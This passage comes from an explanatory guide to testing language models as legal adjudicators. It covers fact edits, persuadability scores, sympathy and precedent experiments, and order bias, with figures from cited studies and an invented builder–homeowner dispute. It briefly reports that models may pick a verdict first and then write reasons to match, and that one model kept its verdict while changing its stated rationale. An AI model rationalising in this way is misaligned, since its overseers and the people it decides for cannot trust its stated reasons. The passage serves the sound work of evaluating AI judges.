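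Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, had legal collaborators edit one decisive fact in each of 500 criminal cases, such as the grade of an injury or the quantity of a drug. They counted how often the model changed its cited article of law, its charge or its sentence in the direction the law required. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model:

| Version of the model | Share of edits with the expected change |
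|---|---|
| Before legal training | 43% |
| After training on a larger model's written reasoning | 61% |
| After further training that rewarded correct results and consistent steps | 83% |

The larger model that wrote the training examples had the correct judgment for every case. The researchers normally made it reason forward from the facts. When they let it start from the answer and justify it, the fully trained model made the expected change in 60% of cases instead of 83%. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that training a model on rationalisations makes it less responsive to the facts.

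The test supports the conclusion that the model's predictions depend on the edited facts. It doesn't establish Kang and colleagues' stronger claim that the model's written reasoning drives its predictions, because the model could choose a new charge directly from the new fact and then write reasons to match. A predicted sentence may also vary from one run to the next, and about half of random changes would go in the expected direction. A tester who repeats the experiment should therefore rerun the unedited cases too, to get a baseline for the percentages.

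Editing a fact also tests whether the verdict depends on that fact, not whether it depends on anyone's argument about it. With the email dated 2019, a model could work out that the claim is late without reading the homeowner's submission. A separate test is to replace a cited legal authority with an unrelated one, and in *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) the verdict often stayed the same when this was done.

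**An added argument.** The tester can start from a file without D2 and add it. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) describes a similar method for criminal cases. A model first judged facts taken from a description that favoured the prosecution. The same model then wrote a defence lawyer's argument against that judgment, and the judge decided again with the argument in the prompt. This happened at up to three stages: whether the act was an offence, whether it was justified, and whether the person was responsible for it.

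On one set of cases, the model convicted 10.71% of innocent defendants, down from 53.21%, but acquitted 33.93% of guilty ones, up from 3.93%. It responded to the defence arguments, but often when it should have rejected them. In a separate comparison, removing the lawyer raised wrongful convictions from 23.20% to 38.80%. Jeong and Lee conclude that the lawyer makes verdicts "fairer rather than sharper", because it shifts the model's threshold for convicting without improving the model's reasoning.

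Adding an argument can therefore change a verdict because the argument is good, or because the model favours whichever side has just received more support. A tester who adds D2 should also test a defence that plainly fails, such as a settlement about a different house. If both additions help the homeowner equally, the model is not distinguishing between them.

### Reducing the number of runs

A real file may contain hundreds of passages, so deleting them one at a time would take hundreds of runs, even if each deletion is tested only once. Several methods require fewer runs.

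To find the five most important of 200 passages, *TracLLM* divides them into ten groups, scores each group, keeps the best five, splits each of those in half, and repeats until single passages remain. This takes about 60 group scores. If the scores came from leave-one-out, D1 and D2 could land in different groups, each making up for the other's removal, and the search could drop both. Shapley scores reduce that risk. *TracLLM* also averages only the largest contributions of each passage, for example the top fifth, because an argument may matter only in certain combinations. This helps rank the passages, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect.

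ContextCite, an earlier method that *TracLLM* describes, deletes random sets of passages and fits a simple formula in which each passage adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Some of these deletions remove D1 and D2 together, which leave-one-out never does. But because the amounts are fixed, the formula cannot represent that the second defence adds almost nothing once the first is present.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that a tester can estimate every leave-one-out score to a chosen accuracy with a number of model runs that doesn't grow with prompt length. The method partly fades many passages at once, in random proportions, and calculates how the output responds. The proof assumes that the effects of complicated combinations shrink quickly. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, and each run takes more computation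 than an ordinary one. The researchers tried it on a small model with 12 passages, where they say that deleting each one directly may be faster. Even accurate estimates would be close to zero for D1 and D2, because they are still leave-one-out scores.

Cheng and colleagues avoid extra runs altogether. They trained a simple formula to predict leave-one-out scores from the model's attention, internal weights that govern how much it draws on each part of the prompt. The formula scores every passage during the run that produces the answer. Leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long on the same questions. The formula was also better than leave-one-out at finding the evidence that human annotators had marked, with a lead of 20 to 42 percentage points on questions where no single deletion had much effect.

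That success makes the method less suitable for testing dependence. Cheng and colleagues want to find the passages relevant to a question, whether or not they influenced the model, and their method often finds them even when the model answers wrongly. It could highlight the settlement in a case where it had no effect on the model's decision. A tester can use such scores to choose which passages to delete first, but still has to delete them and rerun the case.

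## Changing how well and how sympathetically each side is argued

Ablation changes what a party argues. To measure persuadability, a tester leaves the dispute alone and changes who argues it.

### The procedure

The advocates can be language models of different ability. For the builder's case, the steps are:

1. Give every advocate the same facts. Ask each for the best submission it can write for the builder, and another for the homeowner.
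2. Pick one submission for each party at random, always from two different advocates, and let the model under test decide.
3. Repeat until each pair of advocates has met about 100 times, with each advocate on the builder's side in about half of the trials.
4. Count each advocate's wins.

Having the advocates switch sides cancels out the effect of the merits. If the builder has a much stronger case, each advocate benefits from it equally often, so each would win about half the time if the advocacy had no effect on the model's decisions.

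Suttle and Lillis turn the count into a measure called pairwise persuadability:

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, p₂ is 50/200, or 0.25. The measure runs from 0, when they win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. Adding 0.5 gives the better advocate's share of the wins. With more than two advocates, Suttle and Lillis add the differences for all the pairs and divide by twice the total number of trials. They call the result population persuadability.

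Chance alone produces a score above zero, because the formula ignores the sign of each difference. With 100 trials per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04 on average.

### Results from 15 split appeals

Like Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, Suttle and Lillis used appeals on which the judges had disagreed. They took five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. The advocates were GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 300 words per submission. For each side of each case, every advocate wrote five submissions from the facts alone and five from the facts and a summary of the arguments made in the real appeal. That produced 300 submissions per advocate and 1,200 in all.

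Each of the 20 judge set-ups then decided the same 1,200 randomly drawn trials. Many set-ups differed only in how much reasoning the model was allowed. Population persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time on average. Against the weakest advocate, the strongest won 63% to 91% of trials, depending on the judge. The widest gap was usually between GPT-5.1, the most persuasive advocate, and GPT-4o, the least persuasive. Larger models tended to be less persuadable than smaller ones from the same company, with exceptions, and extra reasoning had no consistent effect. All the leading models tested date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

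The table shows six of the set-ups. The persuadability scores are for advocates who had seen only the facts, and the last two columns come from follow-up trials.

| Judge | Population persuadability | Verdicts reversed when the order changed | Verdicts changed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.10 | 18% | 11% |
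| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning (3.1 Pro in the follow-ups) | 0.11 | 11% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.19 | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.20 | 26% | 93% |

### Why a low score can mislead

GPT-5-nano at minimal reasoning had the lowest score of all 20 set-ups, which on its own would suggest that it was the judge least swayed by advocates. Suttle and Lillis ran the follow-up trials to find out whether low scorers had analysed the case for themselves or could not tell good submissions from bad ones.

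They first repeated every trial between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their submissions in reverse order. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict in 58% of them, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. It chose the first party 51% of the time, so it showed no clear bias toward either position.

In the one-sided trials, Suttle and Lillis first asked each judge to decide on the facts and the legal question alone. They then gave it the same material in a fresh prompt, plus an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result and nothing from the other side. GPT-5-nano changed its answer 82% of the time. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, but the model gave its less common answer in only 28% of runs without any arguments. It therefore does respond to argument and readily follows a single submission, though it seems unable to choose between two.

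The six set-ups of large closed models changed their answers in 7% to 19% of one-sided trials, compared with 29% to 93% for the other fourteen. This makes it more likely that the large models were hard to persuade because of their own view of the case. The Claude set-ups changed their answers far more often when the same argument challenged an answer they had just given.

Across all the judges, changing the order reversed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, and eight set-ups significantly favoured one position. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order has an effect beyond the models' ordinary instability, because most models' answers varied less than this when they decided without arguments. The comparison is convincing for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its less common answer in only 3% of runs without arguments but reversed 18% of its verdicts when the order changed. It is not convincing for Gemini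 3.1 Pro, which, with less reasoning allowed, gave its less common answer in 11% of runs without arguments. At that rate, two runs on an identical prompt would disagree between 11% and 20% of the time, and changing the order reversed only 11% of its verdicts. Rerunning the two-sided prompts in their original order would have been a better control.

### Legal content or rhetorical form

Persuadability includes the effects of both new points and better presentation. Suttle and Lillis used the summaries of the real arguments to try to separate the two. Good lawyers had argued these appeals, so the summaries probably contained the best points on each side. If judges respond to legal content, giving every advocate those points should help the weak ones catch up and so lower persuadability. It did fall in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but the changes were small and none was statistically significant.

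In a more direct test, Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against itself, with the summary on only one side. They used two advocates and four judges, and the side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with 51% to 68% of the trials. The advantage was larger for GPT-4o, the weaker advocate. Suttle and Lillis calculate that eight out of eight would happen by chance about once in 250 times, but this treats the match-ups as independent when all of them used the same 15 cases. The result is still reasonable evidence that content plays some part, though it doesn't show how large that part is compared with form.

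Suttle and Lillis also compared cases from different countries. Models contain more information about American law than Irish law, so if they are more persuadable on American cases, they may be responding to legal substance they can assess. The models were more persuadable on the American cases than the Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. But the variation across countries was significant in only 13, and with five cases per country, it may reflect the particular cases.

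Another test is whether the models prefer the submissions that experts think are better. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of submissions, both for the same side of the same case, and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, which is not reliably better than the 90 or so expected from guessing. Like the models, both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, but unlike the models, neither rated GPT-4o lowest. The models may be responding to something that lawyers do not value, but the graduates disagreed too often to provide a firm standard for comparison.

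As judges, all four Qwen3 set-ups favoured the advocate who made more arguments, but Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. Submissions that relied mainly on the wording of the law did better overall than those that relied mainly on its purpose. Suttle and Lillis warn against treating this as advice, because advocates might turn to purpose only when the wording doesn't help their case.

A tester can keep the facts and arguments fixed and change only how they are presented. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did this with 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A separate model rewrote each post, and four models from 2024 and 2025 assigned blame. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, mostly within the noise floor. Retelling the story as a neutral first-person or third-person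 account changed 24.3%.

Adding a single sentence also shifted the blame. Writers who added that they had done nothing wrong often came off worse. These disputes had only one narrator. The verdict could take five values, so a changed verdict was not always a reversal. The retellings also dropped the forum's own vocabulary, so they changed more than the perspective. For the builder's case, a lawyer could list the points that both versions of a submission must contain, and an advocate could then write one version plainly and the other as eloquently as possible.

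### Varying the law and the sympathy together

Testing sympathy alone has the same weakness as measuring persuadability alone, because a model that decides at random will not favour sympathetic parties. The remedy is to vary something legally relevant in the same experiment. Suppose the tester writes four versions of the builder's file. The email that acknowledges the debt is dated either 2021, which keeps the claim in time, or March 2019, which does not. The homeowner has either lost a job or just bought a second house. The table gives invented values of p(pay):

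| | Lost a job | Bought a second house |
|---|---|---|
| Email dated 2021 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Email dated March 2019 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Averaged over the two homeowners, the change of date lowers p(pay) from 0.86 to 0.08, an effect of 0.78. Averaged over the two dates, the lost job lowers it from 0.51 to 0.43, an effect of 0.08. This model's decisions follow the law closely but are also slightly affected by hardship. A model that chose at random would show neither effect.

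Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, used this design on American federal judges. They adapted a war crimes appeal from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that his help was specifically directed at the crimes. Half the judges received a precedent that required this proof, which favoured reversing the conviction, and the other half received one that did not require it. The defendant was either a man who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or one who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The judges had 55 minutes to work on the case.

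The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but they upheld the conviction much more often when the defendant was unsympathetic. In their written reasons, they discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendants' characters. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 of these judges with 91 students from elite American law schools, and found that the students followed the precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021), another experiment, with 299 judges from seven countries, also found that precedent had no effect on judges.

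In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the appeal to GPT-4o, running each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences reported in the paper.

| Precedent favours | Defendant | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |
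| Reversing | Sympathetic | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 72% | 61% | 88% |

GPT-4o behaved more like the students. It upheld the conviction 98% of the time when the precedent favoured doing so, and still upheld it 76% of the time when the precedent favoured reversal. Posner and Saran suspect a general bias towards upholding, perhaps because most real appeals fail. The difference between the defendants was not statistically significant. The judges' percentages are rough, since there were only about eight judges for each version.

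Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it to consider sympathy, sympathy still had no effect on its decisions, but the precedent no longer had an effect either. In another trial, they gave it the sympathetic defendant and the precedent for upholding, and told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should look beyond formal rules. It upheld the conviction again, this time giving policy reasons. When a model's reasons change but its verdict doesn't, it may be rationalising, although here the precedent would have justified the verdict anyway.

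Some newer models did respond to sympathy. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both temperatures tested, and GPT-4.1 did at one of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher to the sympathetic defendant at one temperature, and Gemini 3 Pro showed no sympathy effect. In most of these runs, the precedent still mattered more than sympathy.

Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues because they had to shorten its materials. The models that showed sympathy effects all received the full text. But by their own account, the details about the defendants appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. They summarized only the trial judgment and the precedent. Differences between the models may be a better explanation, or the longer documents may have affected the verdict in some other way.

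The reversed effect in Gemini 2.5 Pro has a parallel in Wu's experiment with simulated jurors. On a 15-point scale, the defendant's emotional statement raised the severity of Qwen3's verdicts by 0.59 points on average and lowered the severity of Gemini 3 Flash's by 0.55. A tester should therefore record the direction of any sympathy effect for each model before averaging across models.

### A car accident under two kinds of law

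War crimes appeals are unusual, so Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with a more ordinary dispute, taken from Klerman and Spamann (2022), *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. In that study, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed the damages for a car accident. The injured passenger's pain and similar losses came to $750,000. Nebraska law would award the full amount, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

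The experiment varied which of these states the accident happened in, with both people living in the other. It also varied whether the court sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place of the accident, or in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. Klerman and Spamann treated that as the state where both people lived. The third change was whether the passenger or the driver was the more sympathetic party. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges and no evidence that sympathy did.

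In *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), GPT-5 decided each of the eight versions 25 times and followed the law in all 200 runs. The judges had followed it 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law 100% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50%. None of them showed a sympathy effect.

GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it applied the same legal idea whatever the court's rule was, always choosing the state where both people lived. That choice followed the law in every South Dakota run and in no Wyoming run. Only the breakdown by court distinguishes this consistent behavior from guessing, just as only the follow-up trials revealed the problem with GPT-5-nano.

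GPT-4o made all 21 of its errors in South Dakota cases where Kansas law should have applied. In 12 of them, it relied on where the parties lived after the accident, a mistake the human judges often made too. In seven, it mentioned that Nebraska had no cap. The judges also seemed to avoid the cap, applying it in 31% of cases when the law required it in 46%, but none of the judges who wrongly chose Nebraska law in those South Dakota cases mentioned it. GPT-5 applied the cap exactly as often as the law required.

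The 52% figure probably understates how well the judges did. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's flexible test always points to the state where both people lived, so a judge who weighed the other connections differently may not have made an error. Among the 61 judges, 22 of the 48 with South Dakota cases reached the expected answer, compared with 10 of the 13 with cases under Wyoming's clear rule. GPT-5 was still more consistent, though all 200 of its runs concerned versions of one dispute.

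### How much persuadability is right

Suttle and Lillis do not think there is a correct level. The score depends on both the advocates and the difficulty of the cases. If a tester replaced GPT-4o with a stronger advocate, most judges would probably score lower even though they had not changed. Two models can also share a score of 0.20 for different reasons. One might respond to a defence that only the better lawyer found, and the other to better prose.

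Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, who would be an obvious benchmark, and they point out that most existing comparisons use people without legal expertise. The experiments on sympathy do include judges. In those experiments, GPT-4o ignored an irrelevant fact that influenced the professional judges. Posner and Saran see this as a weakness rather than an improvement, because GPT-4o decided like the students, and hardly anyone thinks students are better judges than professionals. In their view, experienced judges depart from rules to avoid unjust results, and a model that never does so lacks part of the skill of judging.

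That argument is stronger for the damages cap than for the war crimes appeal. A judge who avoids the cap may believe that all injured people deserve full compensation, but a judge who reverses a conviction because the defendant seems decent treats people differently for the same acts. Professionals may be better than students overall and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. Posner and Saran concede that remorse might have some bearing on what the defendant intended, and so might not be wholly irrelevant.

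How much persuadability a legal system should tolerate is partly a political question, as Suttle and Lillis say, because it determines how the system treats people who argue badly. A judge that sides with the stronger advocate in 91% of hard cases would do less harm in a system where both parties had equally good help.

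## Reversing the order of the submissions

An order test keeps both submissions word for word and changes only which one the model reads first, whereas persuadability tests change who argues a side. The right verdict cannot depend on the order, so if a model's verdict changes with it, one of the two verdicts is wrong. A tester can see this without knowing which side should win. In Suttle and Lillis's trials, reversing the order changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

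### The procedure

1. Make two versions of the file, one with the builder's submission first and one with the homeowner's first.
2. Run each version the same number of times with the same settings.
3. Record the winner by name, then note whether that party came first or second.
4. Compare how often verdicts differ between the two orders with how often they differ between reruns of the same order.

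If the prompt calls whichever party comes first "Party A", reversing the order also changes which party is called A, so a model that favours the letter A will look like one that favours first place. *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) reports that earlier research on multiple-choice tests attributed most inconsistencies to the letters rather than the places. The tester can avoid this problem by calling the parties "the builder" and "the homeowner" in both versions. If the prompt must use letters, the tester needs four versions, so that each party appears under each letter in each place.

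Each submission also has to make sense whether it comes first or second. If the builder's comes first, its replies (B1 and B2) answer defences that have not yet appeared, and a phrase like "as explained above" may refer to nothing. These problems make one version harder to follow than the other. Stating both defences briefly in the shared facts and deleting phrases that refer to other parts of the file keeps the two versions comparable.

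The reruns in step 4 supply the noise floor, but subtracting it can make the effect of order look too small. Suppose p(pay) is 0.90 when the builder comes first and 0.60 when the homeowner does. Two runs in different orders will disagree 42% of the time. Two runs in the same order will disagree 18% of the time with the builder first and 48% with the homeowner first, or 33% on average. The difference is only 9 points, although the order changes the builder's chances by 30. In general, if p₁ and p₂ are the two values of p(pay):

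disagreement between orders − average disagreement within an order = (p₁ − p₂)²

The subtraction is a good way to find out whether order matters. To report how much it matters, the tester should give p₁ − p₂ itself.

### Two judges with the same flip rate

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, use three measures:

- **Repetition stability** is the share of identical reruns that give the most common verdict, averaged over the cases. A judge that finds for the builder in nine runs out of ten scores 0.9 on that case. The scale doesn't start at zero. With two possible verdicts and three reruns, as in some of Shi and colleagues' tests, a judge that tossed a coin would average 0.75.
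- **Position consistency** is the share of cases in which the same party wins in both orders. With no ties, it equals one minus the flip rate.
- **Preference fairness** shows which way the flips go. If the judge has to name a winner, the formula reduces to (S − F) / N. S is the number of cases in which whoever comes second wins both times, F is the number in which whoever comes first does, and N is the number of cases. The score runs from −1 to 1, and despite the name, the fairest score is 0.

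The table gives invented results for two judges that each decided 100 cases in both orders.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Same party wins in both orders | 80 | 80 |
| Whoever comes first wins both times | 1 | 10 |
| Whoever comes second wins both times | 19 | 10 |
| Position consistency | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Preference fairness | 0.18 | 0 |
| Identical reruns that disagree | 2% | 20% |

Both judges flip their decision in 20% of cases when the order of the submissions is reversed. Judge Y flips just as often when the same case is rerun in the same order, so the order has no measurable effect on it, and running each case more often would make its results more reliable. Judge X consistently favours the party placed second, and running it more often in one order would only repeat the error. If neither position had an advantage, 20 flips would split at least as unevenly as 19 to 1 about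 once in 25,000 times. A split must reach 15 to 5 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so 13 to 7 would be unremarkable.

On the DevBench benchmark, Shi and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same position consistency, 0.76, but different preference fairness. Claude scored 0.22, close to the maximum possible with that consistency, so nearly all its inconsistent verdicts favoured the second answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored −0.02, so its inconsistent verdicts were split almost evenly between the first and second answers.

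Unlike Judge Y, GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always gave the same verdict when the prompt stayed the same (its repetition stability was 0.99). So most of its inconsistent verdicts were real effects of order, which went in opposite directions on different pairs and cancelled out in the total. A preference fairness near zero can therefore mean that a judge is unbiased, unstable, or biased in different directions on different cases, and the reruns are needed to tell which.

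### Close contests

Shi and colleagues collected more than 150,000 judgments from 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier. On the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, position consistency ranged from 0.57 to 0.82. A model's lean could change from one benchmark to another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which leaned clearly on DevBench, scored 0.01 on MT-Bench, and GPT-4 moved from 0.02 on MT-Bench to −0.13 on DevBench. Judges flipped most when the two answers were about equally good. The gap in quality predicted flips much better than the length of the texts, which predicted very little.

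Part of that last relationship follows from how Shi and colleagues calculated the gap. They used the judge's own verdicts to calculate how often each model's answers won, counting every inconsistent pair as half a win, and took that rate's distance from 50%. A judge that flips on every pair will therefore produce a gap of zero however different the answers are, and position consistency can never be less than twice the gap.

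Later studies set the quality gap between answers in advance and still found more inconsistency when the gap was small. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built an easy set of comparisons using answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard set in which one model wrote all the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent between the two orders on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat on 14% and 44%. Feng and colleagues did not subtract a noise floor, so some of the increase may be ordinary instability, which also tends to grow in close cases. Graduate students were inconsistent on 15% of easy pairs and 33% of hard ones, but different students judged the two orders, so those figures include disagreements between people.

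Labruna and colleagues varied the difficulty by removing information. They asked five models Italian reading questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. With the relevant passage attached, Gemini 1.5 chose the right answer 93% of the time when that answer came first and 91% when it came second. Without the passage, the figures were 77% and 61%.

Their last experiment is the closest to adjudication. It used 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In each pair, one reply had succeeded and the other, similar in content, had not. The models had to pick the more persuasive reply without seeing the original post, and all five did much better when the successful reply came second. Gemma 3 12B picked it 82% of the time when it came second and 30% when it came first, so on at least 52% of the pairs it must have chosen the second reply in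 both orders. All five models were small or are now old, and leaving out the post made the task harder than deciding from a legal file would be. Even so, a tester who has measured which position a model favours on factual questions shouldn't assume that it favours the same position on opposing arguments. On another dataset, of answers to open-ended questions, four of the five models did better when the preferred answer came first.

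### Where the facts go in the prompt

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models choose between summaries of 200 recent *Guardian* science articles. At first, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. Making the summaries nearly equal in length reduced this to 57%. When the models had to pick a winner, reversing the order of the summaries flipped between 24% and 53% of their verdicts.

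The researchers also moved the article, placing it before both summaries in one layout and after them in the other. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge leaned towards the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first on 52% of pairs and whichever came second on 1%. With the article last, the figures were 7% and 26%.

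In the builder's case, the statement of facts takes the place of the article. A tester who puts the facts at the top might find a lean towards the first party, but this could become a lean towards the second if the adjudicator's template puts the facts at the end. The test should therefore use the same layout as the adjudicator's template.

Zarei and colleagues also reran identical prompts, with the article last. GPT-OSS-120b changed its verdict on about 24% of pairs when the order changed, but 15% of its verdicts changed between identical runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict on about 33% of pairs when the order changed, and only 4% of its verdicts changed between identical runs. The order therefore explains most of DeepSeek's changes but less than half of GPT-OSS's.

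### Estimating how far a model leans

A tester can separate a model's lean from its view of the case using log-odds. Let L₁ be the log-odds of payment when the builder comes first, and L₂ the log-odds when the homeowner does. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that, if the order adds a fixed amount in favour of one place:

strength of the builder's case = (L₁ + L₂) / 4

lean towards first place = (L₁ − L₂) / 4

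The formulas divide by four because each quantity raises one party's score and lowers the other's by the same amount, so it counts twice in the log-odds for each of the two orders. With p(pay) at 0.90 and 0.60, L₁ is 2.20 and L₂ is 0.41, so the strength is 0.65 and the lean is 0.45. Without the lean, the log-odds would be twice the strength, or 1.30, which makes p(pay) 0.79. A single order gives only the sum of strength and lean, so it can't show how much each contributes.

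Zhang and colleagues estimated how strongly three models leaned towards the first or second summary when comparing summaries of news articles. A negative estimate means the model favoured the second. The last column gives each estimate as the chance that the model would pick the first of two equally good summaries, excluding ties.

| Judge | Estimated lean | Chance of picking the first |
|---|---|---|
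| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each pair of summaries in both orders. It chose the second summary both times on 794 pairs and the first both times on one pair. DeepSeek's estimate was compatible with no lean toward either position. The method assigns each judge a single lean across all cases, which is hard to reconcile with the other studies, where leans changed with the layout and the benchmark. The estimates therefore describe these models on this task with this prompt.

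Order can matter even with only one text to judge. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, asked six models to score texts by choosing from a rubric, a list of scores with a description of each. They rearranged the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge with no position bias would then choose each of the five positions 20% of the time. On one dataset, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time and the last 17%. Rearranging the list changed which answer came top on 15% to 41% of prompts. When a prompt asked about several criteria at once, their order also affected the scores.

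An adjudicator's prompt often ends by listing the possible answers, such as "Answer 'the builder' or 'the homeowner'". The tester should keep that list in the same order while swapping the submissions, then reverse it in a separate test.

### Why the place matters

One explanation concerns attention, the weights that govern how much a model draws on each earlier part of the prompt. The model can draw on the first submission as it processes all the text that follows, which may give early text more influence. The last submission has the advantage of being close to the point where the model gives its verdict. Zarei and colleagues cite research showing that this kind of attention favours early positions, and other research showing that models best use information at the beginning or end of a long prompt. The early and late advantages would work against each other, so some models could favour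 the first submission and others the last. Shi and colleagues add that researchers have eliminated position bias by changing how a model handles attention and encodes position, which is good evidence that these mechanisms contribute to the bias.

Attention alone does not easily explain why the same models favoured the first answer on one dataset and the second reply on Reddit. Labruna and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models learned to favour the later reply from online discussions, where a strong argument often follows a weaker one and rebuts it.

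Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they cannot find a real difference in quality. The results on close contests fit this idea, but Zarei and colleagues' own data support it only weakly. If it is right, the flips should be concentrated among the most similar pairs of summaries. The pairs that flipped were barely more similar than the rest, with average similarity scores of 0.876 and 0.868, where 1 means identical. Zarei and colleagues reply that nearly all the pairs were close paraphrases, so the judges had little basis for choosing between the summaries in any of them.

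### What the remedies hide

The simplest remedy is to average p(pay) over the two orders. A model that always picks the first party then scores 0.50 in every case, which looks like a balanced view even though the model hasn't weighed the dispute at all. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that averaging also doesn't recover the verdict the model would have reached without its lean. In the earlier example, the average is 0.75 and the corrected figure is 0.79. If p(pay) were 0.99 in one order and 0.30 in the other, the average would be 0.65 and the corrected figure 0.87. Some testers instead drop every case in which the verdict flips. Since close cases flip most, that leaves mainly the easy ones, and the model's accuracy on those will overstate its accuracy across all cases.

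A tester can let the judge declare a tie, hoping it will do so instead of picking a winner by position. In Zarei and colleagues' basic test, this option made judges less consistent in six of eight settings. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, outright reversals fell from 27% to 13% of pairs, but on another 26% the model called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never called a tie, yet its flip rate rose from 53% to 70% when the prompt offered the option.

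The tie option worked better when the judges first wrote an analysis of each summary on its own and then compared the summaries on four separate criteria. Adding the tie option and the analyses reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65% compared with judging on the criteria alone. Part of this reduction may come from the judges reading the same analyses in both orders. The judges also became much less decisive. They called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%.

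An adjudicator can't leave a dispute tied. If the evidence on a fact is evenly balanced, the party who had to prove it loses, so the builder would lose a tie on whether the homeowner ever agreed to the price. No such rule settles a question of law, such as whether an email must mention a sum to acknowledge a debt. But Zhang and colleagues prove that when a judge is forced to choose, its verdicts cannot show how often it saw no difference. A judge that picks the builder 60% of the time may slightly favour the builder in every run, or it may see a tie in most runs and pick a winner arbitrarily.

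To correct for order statistically, Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 models in both orders and fitted a formula with a separate order term for each judge. They tested it on five order-sensitive judges, using data in which only 5% of the comparisons appeared in the reverse order. The corrected results predicted human preferences about as well as with balanced data, while results that pooled the judges and ignored order became markedly worse.

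The correction can sometimes work even if no pair of chatbots appears in both orders, because each chatbot meets many opponents. The builder and the homeowner meet only once, so a tester has to run their case in both orders. A single order term for each judge also hides any position bias that varies from case to case, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's seems to have done. Cai and colleagues stress that removing the effect of position does not make a judge agree with people.

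Feng and colleagues compared six models trained as judges with the general models they came from. On the hard pairs, five became more consistent and one became less so. The best were still inconsistent on 44% of pairs. They also got a smaller improvement without training. Having a model write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every comparison reduced inconsistency by 16%. The equivalent for an adjudicator would be to set out the legal test before comparing the parties.

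Training for consistency can also reward the wrong rule, since any rule that ignores the order of the submissions will give consistent decisions. A model could learn to favour the longer submission and so reach the same decision in either order.

### A judge that ignores one side

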